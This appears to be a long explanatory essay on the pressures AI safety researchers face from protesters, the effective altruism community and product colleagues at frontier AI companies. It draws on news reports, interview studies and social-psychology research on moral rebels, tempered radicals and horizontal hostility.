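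Later that month, a march called Stop the AI Race went from Anthropic's headquarters to those of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Trazzi, one of the organisers, told reporters that AI capable of automating AI research could cause human extinction, and that the companies' chief executives admitted the risk. He called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

Protesters kept returning to the offices through the rest of the year. In July, hundreds met outside OpenAI and marched to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). In August, a group in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). In October, protesters rallied again at OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest.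 The organisers wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now’*).

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Coxon was in the crowd, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), so staff could now see a recent colleague among the people protesting against them. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) saw police arrest at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, then form a wall around the entrance.

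Few employees have commented publicly on the protests. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some had begun to acknowledge an image problem, but that does not mean they think the protesters are right. Staff and protesters sometimes agree on the underlying issue. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development, according to Nolan. A ban on recursive self-improvement would go further, but it addresses the same fear. Some employees may therefore agree with much of the protesters' message and object mainly to being told to quit.

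### Threats and violence

Protest groups disagree about breaking the law. Goldman (2026) explained in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the founders of Stop AI had been involved in PauseAI. Elmore said she threw them out because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects if it involves breaking the law. Stop AI has blocked doors and accepted arrest, but says it has always been nonviolent. The threats against AI companies are separate from these protests, although one of the most serious allegations concerns a founder of Stop AI.

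In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that a Stop AI co-founder was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders during an internal dispute, in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026, when Stop AI said it had removed him and Reichstadter from the group in 2025.

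On 10 April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, a 20-year-old man from Texas, also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI chief executives and investors, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

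PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, and in one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. Stop AI said he joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would. Both groups have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, but their claims are specific enough for investigators to check against the messages.

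Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, told Goldman that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping together people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. These positions are compatible, because frightening rhetoric might push a few people towards violence while most who hear it write to Congress. A single attack can't show how often either happens.

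Other threats have no clear connection to AI safety activism. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. He left without violence or an arrest. Ellis and colleagues reported that in the same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a user who told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke after its answers had frustrated him.

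All these incidents targeted executives, whole offices or employees in general, rather than safety staff in particular. But an order to shelter in place applies to everyone in the building. Employees who have been through one may find it harder to see a protester as harmless, even though almost all protesters outside these offices are peaceful.

### Courted by the same community

The AI safety community sometimes treats company staff with contempt, but in his May 2026 post, Rowe described an effective altruism movement busy trying to win them over. He heard every day about the money that Anthropic's employees were expected to give away, and he knew many people who spent more time trying to influence those employees than working out how to do good. New acquaintances seemed to want him to introduce them to his richer and more powerful friends.

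The jobs also carried prestige. Rowe was leaving a job to start a narrowly focused charity, and the community kept hinting that this was a mistake. People urged Rowe to move to San Francisco, with one promise being 10 to 1,000 times more influence over the future. Rowe had also turned down better-paid jobs that others described as impactful, and admitted to finding them tempting. In this account, people are pushed towards the AI industry and its money, and those who stay away may feel judged for it.

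Rowe offered these as personal feelings and was unsure how accurate they were. One commenter suggested that people simply disagreed with Rowe about what would do the most good. Another had seen no concrete evidence that anyone was making the claim about 10 to 1,000 times more influence. Others recognised the description, including one who said that more and more people were pretending to be interested in effective altruism to improve their chances of funding. Nobody has measured how common any of this is, but a lot of money is involved. Anthropic's flotation in November was the largest ever, and Pho reported that it created new paper millionaires in San Francisco.

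The same network can both befriend and condemn Anthropic's staff, partly because its members disagree about whether the company can be steered. Those who think it can have good reason to befriend employees, while those who think it can't may prefer to shame them into leaving. Both groups focus on employees because they believe a few companies may decide humanity's future.

A charity director might think that Anthropic should not exist and still ask one of its researchers for a donation, reasoning that the money would do more good with the charity than with the researcher. That may be consistent, but the researcher could reasonably wonder whether the director would stay friendly if Anthropic's shares lost value.

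Prestige can also create contempt. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on Rowe's post, thought that people in less wealthy parts of effective altruism would feel less disdain for those in AI safety if the high salaries came with visibly long hours and sacrifice. A second commenter quoted an observation that frugality was once a hard-to-fake sign of altruism but no longer worked as one. A safety researcher who took the job out of fear of a catastrophe now looks much like one who took it for the shares. Coxon could show he wasn't there for the money by leaving before his shares vested, but an employee who thinks the work is worth doing can't prove their motives that way.

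## Why product colleagues treat safety staff as obstacles

Safety researchers whom protesters criticize for helping to build AI may also hear product colleagues complain that safety staff get in the way of building it.

Few safety staff at frontier companies have described friction with product colleagues in detail. The fullest accounts come from corporate AI ethics staff, and the main psychological explanation comes from experiments on people with no connection to AI.

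### How a launch creates friction

The trouble usually begins with a launch date that the product team can't easily move. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They found that leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and that employees' promotions could depend on meeting those dates.

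Ethics and safety reviews often come after engineers have trained the model. If a reviewer finds a problem at that stage, it is too late to suggest a different design, and the team has to retrain the model, restrict it or launch it anyway. Gabriel (a pseudonym), an ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, thought that earlier reviews would remove most of the anger, and he wondered why teams left them so late.

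The review makes work for the product team too. Someone may have to collect new data, relabel old data or run extra tests. If the company hasn't budgeted for this, ethics staff have to ask the product team to pay. Ethics staff also need help from the engineers who know the model best. Ayesha, another interviewee, described having to ask engineers for help without messaging them too often.

Every product team has to do the work a safety review requires, but no team sees the accidents it prevents. Suppose a review halves the risk of a serious accident, from 2 launches in 100 to 1. Of 100 launches, 98 would have gone well without the review. In one, the review prevents an accident and nobody notices. In the last, the accident happens anyway, and people may conclude that reviews are useless.

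Safety staff have a harder time at companies that base decisions on metrics. As an intern at a large technology company, James was supposed to measure whether making a product less engaging would make it safer. To persuade managers, his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by making the change. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship, so the company kept trying to increase engagement.

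Even perfect evidence might not persuade a company, because an accident would hurt many people who are neither its employees nor its customers. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for much more powerful AI, made a similar point when he left in October 2024. He wrote that companies cut corners partly because their interests differ from society's, and that regulation could narrow the gap (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). On this view, a product manager who resents a safety review may be responding sensibly to the company's incentives.

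### Computing power and the authority to stop a launch

Safety staff and product colleagues also compete for chips. An experiment testing whether a model has hidden aims takes up chips that could otherwise be used to train the next model or serve paying customers.

OpenAI broke a promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That amount would have become a smaller part of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. Even so, OpenAI often refused when the team asked for a fraction of it, according to a person from the team. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

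In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, product managers controlled the schedule and resources, and ethics staff mostly had to persuade them. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of someone else's launch. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he expected that he would have to tell teams to cancel a launch. He thought this put too much pressure on people who were often too junior to make such decisions.

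One remedy is to let staff veto decisions. Rakova, Yang and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference and reported in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) that participants recommended giving people at every level of a company this power. A veto could make safety staff more unpopular, since colleagues can't ignore it as they can advice. It would also give product teams a good reason to consult safety staff early, when changes are easier to make.

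Frontier companies have more formal rules than most of the companies in these studies. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of tests for dangerous abilities and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the rules. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework only 25% for "speak-up culture", because it guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. An employee who thinks a launch breaks the rules can object, but may still worry about being punished for it.

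### How far the interview studies carry over

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed confidentiality agreements or company lawyers had advised them not to take part. Only four interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, so the study mostly gives the ethics side's view of the relationship.

The ethics workers found most of their product colleagues friendly. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, remembered pressure to launch but no antagonism. Others met colleagues who became defensive, or who politely accepted a criticism and said they would do nothing about it. Ayesha described a harsher engineering culture that allowed people to tear each other down, and some of the hostility she met reminded her of racist and misogynist internet forums. Several interviewees thought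 that people from marginalised groups ran greater risks when they objected.

Many product staff may hardly think about ethics teams. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, when this kind of work was newer. Eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. Many said colleagues could treat the subject as taboo and that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Some had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. The question may get managers' attention, but it also implies that colleagues would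 be to blame in a future news story.

Conditions have improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that more companies now have specialists, written rules and early tests for unfairness. Yet more than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Several report that leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Because these figures count studies, we can't use them to estimate how often any one employee meets resistance. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments.

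For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work is closer to that of frontier safety teams. All were involved in red teaming, which means attacking an AI model to find its weaknesses before others do. The researchers concluded that organisational resistance and inertia made the testing less effective. But the interviewees included university researchers and outside contractors as well as company employees, so only some of them dealt with product colleagues every day.

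The launch mechanism should carry over well to frontier companies, which also have deadlines, investors and more powerful product teams. Frequent reorganisations also caused problems for ethics staff by breaking up the friendships they relied on to persuade people. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. OpenAI has moved its safety teams twice in less than two years, which may have had a similar effect.

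Other findings may not transfer to frontier safety staff, who are often highly paid researchers with technical skills that product teams respect, and some of whose work improves the product. They are probably harder to ignore than a volunteer who runs fairness checks in the evenings. But the benefit of their work can be even harder to demonstrate, because a safety researcher may be worried about something no model has done yet, while an ethics worker can show that a model treats two groups differently today.

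### The product team's side

Siva, a director at a large technology company, bristled when Ali and colleagues asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said that a small team couldn't possibly keep auditing every product, and that each product team already had its own standards and launch reviews. He added that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so his confidence may have been misplaced. His point about numbers is still a good one, because if a few reviewers have to approve everything, either queues will be long or reviews will be shallow.

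Some safeguards also block harmless uses. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 90 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. That might be a good trade if the 90 requests were for help making a virus, but a bad one if they were for rude jokes. Product colleagues hear from the users whose harmless requests were blocked, so they have good reason to ask how much harm the filter prevents.

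Delaying a release can hurt users as well as profits. If a new model gives better medical information, a delay makes people wait for it. These people are hard to identify, as are those a delay saves from an accident, and a fair review would count both. The argument against delay is weaker when a rival already offers something just as good, because then the delay mostly hurts the company.

Reviewers sometimes lack the knowledge to give useful advice. Deng and colleagues found that people with backgrounds in ethics, law or design often struggled to turn principles into instructions that engineers could follow. Some people who ran fairness tests applied every measure in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant. In the interviews by Ali and colleagues, engineers who received such tools asked what score they had to reach. Often nobody could tell them, which gave them a reasonable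 objection to the requirement.

Product colleagues can overestimate how much safety work will hurt a product, though. Some teams assumed that making a model fairer would always make it less accurate. Dave often heard this worry but didn't find that it came true.

People also disagree about the danger itself. In 2024, prominent AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought fears of AI destroying humanity were overblown, according to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. They argued that AI could help with real threats such as pandemics and climate change. A product manager who agrees with them needn't be greedy or careless to think that a team devoted to catastrophic risk is wasting chips.

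### Why a moral objection can sting

Colleagues might dislike safety staff personally because of do-gooder derogation as well as deadlines. Social psychologists use this term for people's tendency to put down someone whose moral stance seems like a criticism of their own.

In the first of four studies in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008), participants who had given a speech against their own views disliked a person who had refused on principle to do the same. Uninvolved observers, however, preferred that person to someone who had obeyed.

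In another of the studies, participants evaluated someone who had supposedly taken part before them. The task was to pick the culprit from a line-up of burglary suspects in which the obvious choice was the only Black man. People who only observed preferred a person who refused to choose and called the task offensive, but people who had already accused the Black suspect disliked the refuser, seemingly because they thought the refuser would dislike them. Their hostility weakened if they first had a chance to feel good about themselves.

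Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, looked for the same reaction outside such artificial tasks by asking meat-eating students about vegetarians. In their first study, 47 students each wrote down three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The students also rated the morality of vegetarians and meat-eaters on a seven-point scale and guessed how vegetarians would rate the two groups. They rated vegetarians about 0.3 points more moral than meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of about 2.9. Students who expected a bigger gap tended to write more negative words (a correlation of -0.52).

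The second study tested whether feeling judged caused the negativity. Half of the 255 students considered how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians, and the other half did so afterward. Those who considered it first gave more negative ratings, 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small but statistically significant.

FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the 2008 work. One came from a large project published in 2015 and the other from a collection of student projects published in 2023.

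*Confounds in “Failed” Replications* (Bressan, 2019) argues that the 2015 attempt was not a fair test. The original researchers had asked participants to spend eight minutes writing about a quality they were proud of, to make them feel good about themselves. The typical essay was 112 words long, compared with only 29 in the online replication. Participants were also supposed to judge a peer, but the typical age difference was 15 years. These are serious flaws, but Bressan admits that nobody could show the replication would have worked without them. Bressan also had a personal stake, because the same project had failed to replicate one of Bressan's own studies. The criticism also doesn't explain the failure in 2023.

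The work on vegetarians has more support. *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* reports that do-gooder derogation replicated when the people being judged had made environmentally friendly choices for moral reasons. The effect appeared only when those choices threatened the observers' view of themselves as good people. Observers who felt no threat rated the moral person more highly than someone who had acted out of self-interest. Feeling judged probably makes people somewhat harsher, but the line-up result is too shaky to rely on.

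The theory suggests that, at an AI company, an engineer who has already approved a launch will resent a colleague who refuses to approve it. An engineer on another team might admire the same refusal. This would help explain why outsiders can admire someone whose close colleagues find them a nuisance.

Nobody has tested at an AI company whether product colleagues treat safety staff as obstacles because they feel morally reproached, and annoyance about delays could produce much the same behaviour. A study could separate the two causes by comparing safety reviewers with lawyers who delay launches for just as long. If colleagues disliked the safety reviewers more, moral reproach would be the likelier cause. Some ethics staff already act as if moral language makes things worse. Kate, who had worked in AI ethics at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness"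 or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

Insulting labels make moral objections easier to dismiss. In online arguments about AI, people who expect it to destroy humanity are often called "doomers", and people who want to slow it down are called "decels", short for decelerationists. These labels shift attention from whether a model is safe to the objector's temperament. They are also inaccurate for many safety staff. Someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not expect human extinction or want a pause. When Leike and another leading safety researcher resigned from OpenAI in 2024, some people online joked that the real engineers could now get to work. Jokes like this show how people argue about AI in public, but not how often product colleagues talk this way at work.

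### OpenAI after the board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. Although the board had not given safety as its reason, several of its members were known for their concern about AI risk, and Altman had earlier criticised one of them, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

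Employees whose jobs and shares depended on the company could easily have concluded that people worried about safety had nearly destroyed it. Three board members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work, had lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, told Goldman that this "sealed the deal" and that people who thought mainly about AGI safety became increasingly marginalised. However, he had begun to worry about the company's culture before the crisis and had no access to its leaders' discussions, so his account is good evidence of how one employee experienced the change but weaker evidence of its cause.

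The disagreements soon reached Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, who often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, according to Meyer. Sources familiar with the launch of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, said that staff had only nine days to test its safety. If an executive has to settle such disputes repeatedly, the problem goes beyond personalities. It suggests that the company hasn't decided in advance how much testing is enough.

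Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the Superalignment team with Leike, resigned the day after that launch was announced. Leike followed, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also thanked his colleagues warmly and told the remaining employees he was counting on them to change the culture. He criticized the company's priorities but didn't accuse product staff of mistreating anyone.

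By August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained at OpenAI. He described those who left as "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. His estimate covers only people who worked on long-term risks, not those working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. Some members of the dissolved Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects.

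Relations between OpenAI and its safety staff seem to have fallen short of open hostility. The company told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. When Brundage left two months later, OpenAI disbanded his team and spread its members among other teams, but it praised his plan to do independent research and offered him funding, computing power and early access to models. Brundage still thought that people should work there, as long as they remembered that what they said and did would shape the company's culture.

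### Disputes in 2026 and differences between companies

Some newer disputes are about what OpenAI sells rather than how long it spends on testing. In February 2026, the North Dakota radio station KFGO relayed two reports from the same week. A researcher had resigned over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate people. OpenAI had also dismissed a top safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, and she called this "absolutely false".

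The company punished her for opposing a product if her account is right, but OpenAI's account is that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. The order of events doesn't show which is true, since an employee can oppose a product and also break the rules at work. Either way, other safety staff who hear about the case may become more cautious about opposing the next product. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October gave them another reason to wonder about its reasons for dismissing people.

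Anthropic might have less of this friction. Safety researchers founded it, it presents safety as part of its purpose, and Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to focus more on safety, moved there in 2024. A safety researcher stands out less at a company where many people fear AI. In September 2026, Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of Coxon's criticism and kept their jobs.

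Research on other workplaces gives this idea some support. Studies disagree about how organisations treat members who raise moral objections, but some suggest that an objection can win approval by reaffirming shared values (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016). A safety researcher at Anthropic can base an objection on the company's stated purpose, which makes it sound more loyal.

But Anthropic also has launch dates, investors and a limited number of chips, and Marks himself named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building. A strong safety identity could even make some criticism more painful, because an engineer who joined Anthropic for its carefulness has more to lose from hearing that it is careless than one who never thought about the matter. If do-gooder derogation works as Minson and Monin describe, that engineer might react more sharply.

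Google DeepMind may most resemble the companies in the ethics studies, because it belongs to a very large business with many products and layers of management. Its safety staff may therefore face more of the indifference that Ali and colleagues found, and less open conflict. This is a guess from the company's structure, since none of these studies compares how product colleagues treat safety staff at the three companies.

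Not everyone with a product job wants to go faster. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow down automated AI development, far more people than a few small safety teams could supply. Some of the colleagues who complain about a late review may share the reviewer's fears and still want to launch on schedule.

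## What changes when both pressures act on one person

A safety researcher criticised only by protesters can get sympathy from colleagues, and one criticised only by colleagues can get it from friends in the AI safety community. When both groups disapprove, it is hard to please one without making things worse with the other. Publicly criticising the company might win back friends who see the researcher as complicit, but product colleagues could take it as proof of disloyalty. Working all weekend to get a launch out on time would please those colleagues but appal the researcher's friends.

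Nobody has measured the combined effect of these two pressures on AI company staff. The closest evidence concerns people in other jobs who tried to change their organisations from within, and small groups that are least friendly towards the groups most similar to them.

### Tempered radicals

Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, gave the name "tempered radicals" to people who are committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. One of their examples was a woman executive who is both a feminist and loyal to her company. Glessmer (2025) explains in a set of reading notes, *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995)*, that "tempered" means these people are moderate, are tough like tempered steel, and have a temper.

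Tempered radicals seem too radical to some people and too conservative to others, so both sides may accuse them of hypocrisy. Meyerson and Scully, who considered themselves tempered radicals, thought this accusation was usually mistaken because observers assume that one identity is real and the other is an act to win approval, when the person sincerely holds both. For example, a safety researcher might talk about customers' trust in a product meeting and about human extinction at dinner, and mean what they say both times, but someone who heard both conversations could wonder which one was an act.

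Some tempered radicals keep their distance from one group so that the other won't identify them with it. They don't quite fit into the other group either, so many feel isolated, especially as they become more senior. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing for people who want to change their workplaces, warns that tempered radicals feel ambivalent much of the time. Many find this so uncomfortable that they leave or become like everyone else.

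Those who stay tend to raise objections carefully, in language their colleagues already accept. The briefing describes Jennifer Donaldson, a senior manager at a medical equipment company, whose male colleagues turned meetings into shouting matches. When they interrupted her, she told them she wouldn't waste her time there unless they listened to each other. She had framed a complaint about the men's behavior as a point about efficiency, and the company's president thanked her. Elsa Jackson, a Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company, thought its advertisements stereotyped Caribbean women as housekeepers and nannies. She rehearsed her objection with trusted colleagues in another department before raising it, and the company quickly withdrew several campaigns.

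Tempered radicals are so careful that their colleagues rarely notice they are challenging the culture. This protects them at work, but it also means outsiders can't see the challenge either. Kate, the AI ethics worker who avoided the word "ethics" with product teams, may have been more persuasive as a result, but an activist listening to her would have heard someone helping to improve a product.

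Meyerson and Scully also recommended small wins, which are modest changes that pose no great risk to anyone and show how much an organisation will tolerate. They admitted that this can be slow, and that people who take whatever opportunities come up can lose sight of the larger problem. Holly Elmore makes a similar complaint about safety staff. A researcher may be proud of persuading a company to run an extra month of tests, but a critic who thinks the model shouldn't exist will hardly count that as a win.

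The 1995 paper drew on interviews, conversations, archives and its authors' own experience. According to Meyerson (2004), the project began with 30 interviews with people as varied as neurosurgeons and secretaries. Meyerson later interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who described themselves as "change agents". People who had given up are unlikely to describe themselves that way, so the research may make the position look easier to sustain than it is. Both stories in the briefing also end happily, as stories meant to encourage readers often do.

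### Horizontal hostility

Research on horizontal hostility suggests that activists may not feel warmest towards the company employees who share their fears. White and Langer used the term in 1999 for the dislike a committed minority feels for a similar but more mainstream group.

The explanation is that members of a small, committed group value what sets them apart from the majority. A similar but milder group threatens this because outsiders may lump the two together, which makes the committed group seem closer to the majority. Outsiders won't confuse it with a group that is plainly different. In AI, protesters would be the committed group, safety staff the milder one, and engineers who never think about catastrophe part of the majority. If the theory holds here, activists will be harsher on a safety researcher who agrees with them about the danger than on an engineer who doesn't care.

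White, Schmitt and Langer (2006), in *Horizontal Hostility*, tested the idea in three studies. As expected, members of small political parties in Greece were cooler towards similar parties closer to the mainstream. The researchers then asked vegetarians and vegans to rate each other, and reminded some participants of meat-eaters. The reminder made vegetarians more positive about vegans but made vegans more negative about vegetarians. The sample was small, with 76 vegetarians and 37 vegans.

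The third study also found a way to reduce the hostility. Students at Dartmouth College rated a similar but more mainstream college less favourably when the researchers drew attention to the mainstream, and more favourably when the researchers reminded them of a minority identity the two colleges shared.

A larger study, Rothgerber's *Horizontal Hostility among Non-Meat Eaters* (2014), asked 431 vegetarians and vegans why they avoided meat. Ethical vegetarians did so for animals or the environment, and health vegetarians at least partly for their own health. Vegans with ethical motives rated ethical vegetarians more favourably than health vegetarians, with averages of 5.63 and 4.89 on a seven-point scale. Rothgerber had expected vegans to be cooler towards ethical vegetarians because the two groups were more alike. He concluded that motives often matter more than diet in these judgements.

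Other participants had to rate meat-eaters first. Ethical vegans in this group gave ethical vegetarians 4.86 and health vegetarians 4.47. Both ratings were lower than the first group's, but the drop was almost twice as large for ethical vegetarians, who shared the vegans' motives. Sharing the critics' motives may therefore help a safety researcher, but less so when the critics are thinking about the rest of the industry. If so, a protest outside the company's office is a bad place for researchers to explain why they work there, and a quiet dinner may be better.

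"Hostility" is also a strong word for these results. The lowest average rating any group gave another was 4.38, slightly above the middle of the scale. And Rothgerber compared ratings only of people who avoid meat, so the study can't show whether vegans prefer meat-eaters to vegetarians, the comparison that matters most for safety staff and engineers.

The writings of AI companies' critics offer mixed evidence for horizontal hostility. Many in the AI safety community are harder on capabilities staff than on safety staff, the opposite of what it would predict. But one of the sternest forum commenters was harshest on people who did capabilities work and called it safety. That fits the idea that people resent someone close to their own group who blurs its boundary, although the commenter may simply have disliked the dishonesty.

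Activists could also have moral reasons to judge the believer more harshly. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone and helps build it anyway has less of an excuse than someone who has never considered the question. Critics may also address safety staff more often just because safety staff listen. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing activists descriptions of imaginary employees whose jobs and beliefs vary independently. If activists judged a worried engineer as harshly as a worried safety researcher, the belief would matter more than the job.

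A safety researcher who fears a catastrophe could also become less popular inside the company through do-gooder derogation, since colleagues may feel reproached by someone who objects on principle. Colleagues would feel less reproached by a tester who regards safety as an ordinary technical job, and activists would have less reason to call that tester a traitor. Both pressures may therefore be hardest on people who took the job because they were afraid.

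### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the two pressures combine. Suppose a safety researcher thinks an upcoming launch is dangerous. The researcher can stay silent, object internally, criticise the company in public or quit. Each choice brings some disapproval from people inside the company and some from friends and critics outside it.

The social penalty from colleagues is 0 for silence, 2 for an internal objection, 5 for quitting and 6 for public criticism. The penalty from activists is 0 for quitting or public criticism and 3 for silence. It is also 3 for an internal objection, because activists can't see it and assume the researcher said nothing.

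| Choice | Inside | Outside | Total | Total if outside costs double | Total if outsiders see objections and colleagues mind them less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Object internally | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Criticise in public | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quit | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At first, silence carries the smallest total burden, at 3. If the critics become twice as harsh, that total rises to 6, and quitting becomes the least burdensome choice, at 5. The switch happens once the burden from outside has risen by two-thirds, when the total for silence also reaches 5. Harsher criticism never makes an internal objection the best choice in this example, because objecting adds 2 more than silence to the researcher's burden at work and does not reduce the burden from outside.

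If outsiders learn about the objection, its outside cost falls from the original 3 to 1. If colleagues also become more tolerant, its inside cost falls from 2 to 1. The objection then has a total cost of 2, less than the 3 for silence. Neither change is enough alone. The objection costs 3, the same as silence, if only outsiders' knowledge changes, and 4 if only colleagues' tolerance does.

Visibility also changes the effect of harsh criticism. Suppose outsiders can see the objection, colleagues are as intolerant as they were at first, and all outside penalties double. The penalty for objecting is then 4, compared with 5 for quitting and 6 for silence. With these numbers, harsh criticism pushes safety staff to object if the critics can see what happens inside the company, and to leave if they can't.

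The model leaves out conscience, which may make silence unbearable whatever other people think, and the good each choice would do. An objection that stopped a dangerous launch could justify a great deal of awkwardness with colleagues, while a resignation that changed nothing might not justify losing the job. The two pressures also may not simply add up, because disapproval at work could hurt more when a person's friends disapprove too. Time matters as well, since a person resigns only once but may have to explain their silence repeatedly in social settings.

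The researcher could also stop caring what the critics think. Their disapproval would then have no effect, and the researcher would lose nothing by staying silent. This is roughly what happens when tempered radicals become like everyone else. Research on employee silence identifies other reasons people keep quiet, such as believing that speaking up is futile.

### Sustainability managers

Sustainability managers try to reduce the environmental harm their own companies do. Wright, Nyberg and Grant (2012), in *“Hippies on the Third Floor”*, interviewed sustainability managers and consultants in Australia about how they reconciled their work with their sense of identity. The interviewees presented themselves as green change agents, rational managers or committed activists, depending on the setting. The same person might talk about profit in a meeting and about protecting the planet elsewhere.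 This is close to what Meyerson and Scully described.

Carollo and Guerci found similar strains when they interviewed 26 sustainability managers for *'Activists-in-a-suit'*. The managers felt torn between business and their values, and between being insiders and outsiders in their own organisations. Both tensions could easily be familiar to safety staff who own shares in a company they fear.

Not everyone finds such contradictions troubling, though. Allen, Marshall and Easterby-Smith (2015), in *Living with contradictions*, studied how senior managers in northern Europe's energy and power industry combined their recognition of environmental problems with the other things they said and did. Unlike earlier researchers, they found that these managers were not especially concerned with resolving the contradictions. A safety researcher may likewise believe that AI is dangerous and enjoy the job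 without being troubled by the contradiction.

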